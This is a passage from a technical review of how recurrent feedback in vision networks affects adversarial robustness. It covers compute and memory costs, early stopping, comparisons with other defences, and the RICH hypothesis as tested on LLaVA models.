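| PGD, limit on the largest change | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.793 |
| PGD, limit on the total change | 0.625 | 0.657 | 0.766 |

The parameters are the same in each column, so network size can't explain the improvement. But Garcia-Duran and colleagues found a gain only under white-box attacks, with no change under a black-box attack or under textures made for other networks. With 12 iterations, textures made for other networks did more damage than textures made for RAFT itself (0.741 against 0.793, with a limit on the largest change). With 6 iterations, RAFT's own textures did more damage, as expected. The oscillator network showed the same warning sign, and its appearance here with more iterations makes masking a likely explanation for at least part of the gain.

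The benefit also did not carry over to a version of RAFT that the team trained from scratch on coarser images, like those a fly's eye provides. This version scored 0.631, 0.651 and 0.632 with 1, 6 and 12 iterations, respectively. The study used a single trained copy of each network, so even the improvement in the original RAFT could be specific to that copy.

The study's other main model was FlyNet, which simulates the fruit fly's visual system. Its 45,669 neurons are connected according to a map of the synapses in a real fly's brain, and training could adjust only 734 values. FlyNet is recurrent, but it updates only once per video frame. It coped well with flicker, fog and other corruptions, probably because its activity changes gradually, which averages out disturbances that differ between frames. Under PGD it scored only 0.569. Two similar networks without the fly's detailed wiring scored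 0.658 and 0.675, so copying a brain's connections gave no protection against attacks.

The researchers also found that the adversarial textures have the same effect on motion signals as reverse-phi, an illusion seen by both flies and people in which a moving pattern seems to go backwards if its light and dark areas swap between frames. Motion-sensitive neurons judge direction from the correlation between the brightness at one point and the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later, and both the illusion and the textures reverse that correlation. When the team designed textures to reverse it without using FlyNet or its gradients, the network's estimated probability of a collision still fell to about 0.3 for objects on course to hit. The weakness therefore can't be an artefact of the attack, and real flies may well share it.

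## What the extra iterations cost

Recurrent networks usually have fewer parameters than feedforward networks of the same computational depth, but parameter count alone can understate the resources they need. Extra iterations usually increase the number of operations per image, the delay before the network answers, and the memory needed during training. Those resources could instead go to a larger feedforward network or a different defence.

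### Counting operations

Suppose that a forward pass through a trained network costs $F$ operations, and that a feedback pass through the decoders Predify adds to it costs the same. Predify makes one pass of each kind to get its first states and predictions, then one of each in every round. After $T$ rounds the total is

$$2F + 2FT = 2F(1+T)$$

or $22F$ for ten rounds. The error-correction term comes on top of this. To compute it, the network passes each prediction error back through the decoder that made the prediction, which takes about as much work as the prediction did. That adds another $F$ per round, for a total of $32F$.

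Real decoders vary widely in size. In the version of VGG16 that Choksi and colleagues built, three of the five decoders have filters 14 pixels wide, compared with three pixels for VGG16's own filters. Based on the layer sizes they list, a feedback pass takes about $4F$ of computation, so ten rounds with error correction take about $95F$. The decoders for EfficientNetB0 have small filters, and ten rounds take only about $26F$.

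The feedback weights are the only added parameters, however many rounds the network runs, but there can be many of them. The VGG16 decoders have about 84 million weights, nearly six times as many as VGG16's own convolutional layers have. The EfficientNetB0 decoders have about 0.9 million.

### Spending the same operations without a loop

A designer could also use $22F$ operations to run a deeper or wider feedforward network. The table compares the options for a base network with $P$ parameters and $L$ layers, assuming that there are as many feedback weights as forward weights and that each round starts only after the previous one finishes.

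| Network | Parameters | Operations | Forward layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | $P$ | $F$ | $L$ |
| Base network with ten rounds of feedback | $2P$ | $22F$ | $11L$ |
| Deeper feedforward network | $22P$ | $22F$ | $22L$ |
| Wider feedforward network | $22P$ | $22F$ | $L$ |

The wider network needs only about 4.7 times as many filters per layer, because the computation in a convolutional layer grows with the number of input maps times the number of output maps. It should also finish much sooner than the loop, because a graphics chip can compute many filters at once but can't start a round of feedback until it has the states that round depends on.

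Recurrence clearly saves parameters, but whether it also makes better use of operations is an empirical question. On clean photographs, a feedforward network slightly outperformed Spoerer and colleagues' recurrent network when both used the same amount of computation and the number of recurrent steps was fixed. In occlusion experiments by Kang's team, computational depth predicted accuracy whether it came from layers or recurrent steps, and going beyond about eight transformations helped little. The main evidence in favor of recurrence comes from Tran's team, whose gated networks beat a ResNet of equal depth on corrupted images.

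Choksi and colleagues did not test Predify against a feedforward network that uses $22F$ of computation. Work on larger EfficientNets suggests that such a network would be a strong competitor. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) added adversarial images to the training set and normalised the network's activity separately for adversarial and clean images. This improved EfficientNet-B7, a much larger relative of EfficientNetB0, by 6.5% on ImageNet-C and by 0.7% on clean ImageNet images. Larger networks benefited more, and the method adds no computation when classifying an image.

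### Memory during training

The usual way to train a recurrent network is to unroll it and run backpropagation through all the time steps. Each step contributes to the gradient for the shared weights, and computing that contribution requires the network's state at that step. The computer therefore has to store every state until the backward pass reaches it, so the memory for these states grows in proportion to the number of steps. During recognition, it can discard each state once later steps no longer need it.

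The memory needed to store the states from every step limits what researchers can train. Choksi and colleagues trained their decoders on a single feedback step partly because unrolling a network as large as VGG16 for five or ten steps would have been too demanding. One remedy is to store only some of the states and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but requires more computation.

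Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020), in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, avoided storing the intermediate states at all. Like attacks on deep equilibrium models, their method computes the gradient from the state $h^*$ in which the network settles, but with respect to the weights $w$ instead of the image:

$$\frac{\partial h^*}{\partial w} = (I-J)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}$$

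where $F$ is now the update and $J$ measures how it responds to a small change in the state. Everything on the right depends only on the final state, so memory stays the same however many steps the network took to get there. With a single unit and $J = 0.5$, the first factor is 2, which is the sum of the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on. The formula adds up the influence of all the earlier steps without having to revisit them.

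The fixed-point formula requires the network to settle first, and ordinary recurrent vision networks often don't. Linsley and colleagues tested this with Pathfinder, a task in which the network has to mark the contour that starts at a white dot and ignore many distracting ones. They scored the overlap between the marked and the true contour, where 1 is perfect. A network trained by ordinary unrolling for six steps scored 0.98, but when it kept running until step 40, it no longer marked the contour correctly. The same design trained with the fixed-point formula scored at most 0.71, below a feedforward control at 0.78.

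Adding a penalty that pushes the update to contract near the final state fixed this. A 20-step network trained with the penalty and the fixed-point formula scored 0.95 and used about half the memory of the six-step unrolled network. Networks trained for 80 steps scored above 0.90 on much longer contours, which the unrolled networks could not handle within the available memory.

The benefit was much smaller on photographs. The researchers added a recurrent module to a standard network that labels every pixel and separates individual objects, and scored the combined model by panoptic quality, which has a maximum of 100.

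| Training method | Steps | Memory | Panoptic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | – | 9 GB | 39.4 |
| Unrolling | 5 | 17 GB | 41.5 |
| Fixed-point formula with penalty | 5 | 12 GB | 41.4 |
| Fixed-point formula with penalty | 20 | 12 GB | 41.6 |

The recurrent module improved on the feedforward network while using nearly 800,000 fewer parameters, but going from 5 to 20 steps added only about 0.2 points. The extra steps used no more memory, but the module needed four times as many operations. Linsley and colleagues didn't test networks in which several layers update together and exchange feedback. Their method therefore solves the memory problem for some lateral loops, but they haven't shown that it works for top-down feedback across a whole hierarchy.

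### Stopping when the answer is clear

A recurrent network can save operations by stopping early on easy images. Spoerer and colleagues used the same kind of rule as Greco's team, in which the network answers once the entropy of its output falls below a threshold. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to category $k$. If it gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the entropy is 0.33, and if it gives 50% to each, the entropy is 0.69. With a threshold of 0.4, it would answer "cat" in the first case and run another step in the second. Spoerer's team applied the threshold to the average of the outputs from all the steps so far, which tended to be more accurate than the latest output alone.

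At one threshold, the recurrent network classified about half the images quickly and with high accuracy, which left more computation for the harder ones. When the researchers set the threshold so that its average computation matched each feedforward network's, the only significant difference in accuracy across ImageNet and a second set of photographs was at the lowest level of computation, where the recurrent network was 0.7 percentage points worse. It seems to trade a little accuracy on the first pass for better accuracy later.

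One recurrent network can therefore replace several feedforward networks of different sizes, which is useful on a device whose available time or battery power varies. A feedforward network can also stop early if it has extra readouts at intermediate layers, and Spoerer's team added such readouts to their unrolled control. The team used the readouts to predict how long people took to judge whether pictures showed something animate. The recurrent network predicted these times better than the unrolled one did, which is a reason to prefer it as a model of the brain but doesn't mean it needs less computation.

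These results come from clean images, and the savings should shrink on degraded ones. Suppose easy images take one step and hard images take eight. If half the images are easy, the average is 4.5 steps, but if fog leaves only a tenth of them easy, it rises to 7.3. A system that must answer by a deadline, such as one in a car, also has to allow for the longest run, regardless of the average.

An entropy-based stopping rule can also stop the network too early. A corrupted or adversarial image may produce a confident wrong answer on the first pass, and the network then stops before its loops can correct it. Greco's team found that their feedback networks were fast under a similar rule, but mostly because they stopped at very early answers. Running longer is also risky because some networks overthink, though training for stability should reduce this risk. *Computing a human-like reaction time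 metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023) used the method of Linsley and colleagues to train networks for 40 steps. The trained networks could run for more than 40 steps without breaking down, and could take a different number of steps for each image.

### What other defences cost

Many defences against adversarial attacks also require extra computation for every image. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine such defences and measured how much longer each took than the fixed network it was built on. The table lists these slowdowns alongside the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

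| What the defence does while classifying | Running time | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lets activity flow towards a stable state | 2× | −1.7 |
| Adjusts the image in one step, using a learned objective | 4× | +4.9 |
| Adjusts the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 8× | 0.0 |
| Adjusts the image until a detector finds it clean | 40× | −5.5 |
| Adjusts the image to lower confidence in every class | 46× | −2.0 |
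| Corrects the activity of each layer | 59× | +5.6 |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | +33.7 |
| Adjusts the image to restore its natural structure | 407× | −1.0 |
| Adjusts the image until altered copies get the same answer | 518× | +3.7 |

The running times are only rough guides because they depend on the hardware and the code. Even so, longer running times clearly didn't reliably bring more robustness. The second slowest defence made its network slightly worse, and the slowest gained less than a defence that took under a hundredth of the time.

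A defence can also work without extra computation per image. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) used the training images to analyse a trained network's last layer of features once. For each category, they kept the feature directions that vary most and matter most to that category's score, and removed the rest from the final weights. The network's size and speed stayed the same, and its robustness improved consistently across several datasets and architectures.

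Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but this happens before the network is in use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because it includes a ten-step attack. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained on 500 million images, nearly all of them synthetic. Training took more than $10^{21}$ operations, and the network reached 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues took about 360 times fewer operations to train, although its robustness is less certain.

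Adversarial training can be compared with a feedback loop by counting forward passes. An ordinary training step takes about three per image, since computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much work as the forward pass. Adversarial training takes nine times as much, which is 27 forward passes per image, or 13.5 billion for 500 million images. Ten rounds of feedback bring the total for classifying an image to $22F$, adding 21 forward passes each time. On the same network, the loop would use as many operations as all of adversarial training after about 640 million images, which a single camera recording 30 frames a second produces in eight months.

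For a system in heavy use, then, even training that takes a great deal of compute can use less in total than a loop. For one that classifies a few thousand images a day, the loop uses far less. This calculation leaves out the compute needed to train the loop. It also favors the loop by ignoring how much robustness each method provides, since Predify's gains under attack were small.

Bartoldson and colleagues also found that extra training can reduce the computation needed for recognition. They estimate that a network half the most efficient size can reach the same performance with only about 10% more training operations. But extra training also has diminishing returns. They predict that robust accuracy on this task will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations with current methods. The test itself accounts for part of this limit. Three members of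 the team looked at the attacked images that their best network had misclassified and found that many no longer clearly showed the labeled object.

### Do extra steps mainly help robust models?

Training and extra computation may also work best together. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed that extra computation during recognition helps mainly models that already have some robustness. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) predicts that this computation helps more when the components of an attacked image are closer to the model's training data. The idea is that extra steps can't help a model resist an attack that has already made the image unintelligible to it.

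They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a vision-language model that encodes a picture and then answers questions about it in text. One version had no adversarial training, one had light adversarial training of the image encoder alone, and one had extensive adversarial training throughout. A PGD attack tried to make each version name a wrong colour, shape or texture. To add computation, the researchers put a sentence correctly describing the object into the prompt, repeated it up to five times, and told the model to trust the text over the picture. The table gives the average number of PGD steps the attack needed.

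| Adversarial training | Perturbation size | No sentence | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the attack never succeeded against the extensively trained model within 100 steps. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the sentence gives the model the right answer as well as more text to process. Two-thirds of the gain in the last row came from the first mention. Repeating it, which better isolates the effect of computation, added a gain only slightly larger than the standard errors of the two averages.

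A second experiment avoids this problem. The models classified 200 adversarial images made against other networks, either directly or after reasoning in writing. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with extensive training. Only the last two gains were significant by the researchers' threshold. But the gains with no training and with light training differ by three points, or six images, so the results are weak evidence that robust models benefit more.

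Results from larger models strengthen the case somewhat. Reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter model without adversarial training by five points on clean images but only half a point on attacked ones. In a model built for long reasoning, thousands of extra tokens helped significantly only after the researchers made its image encoder more robust.

All of this concerns reasoning steps in language rather than loops inside a vision network. The reasoning works on an image encoder's output and doesn't change how the encoder processes the pixels, whereas top-down feedback changes the visual features themselves. The hypothesis also relies on the model following a written or learned instruction to resist the attack, and a vision network has no obvious equivalent. But one part of the argument also applies to vision networks, because feedback based on a badly wrong first pass tends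 to reinforce the mistake.

The evidence from vision networks is mixed. Predify lowered the corruption error of an EfficientNetB0 that was already robust, as the hypothesis would predict. But when Croce's team re-tested nine defences, the only four gains were on networks with little or no robustness of their own. The other five networks were already robust, and four of them got worse while one stayed the same. This is partly a floor effect, because a network with a robust accuracy of zero can't get worse. Most of these defences also adjusted the image instead of sending feedback between layers.

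A direct test of RICH in vision networks would be to train copies of one recurrent design with different amounts of adversarial training, then run each copy for different numbers of steps under attacks that account for the recurrence. If RICH holds, each added step should raise robust accuracy more in the copies that had more adversarial training.
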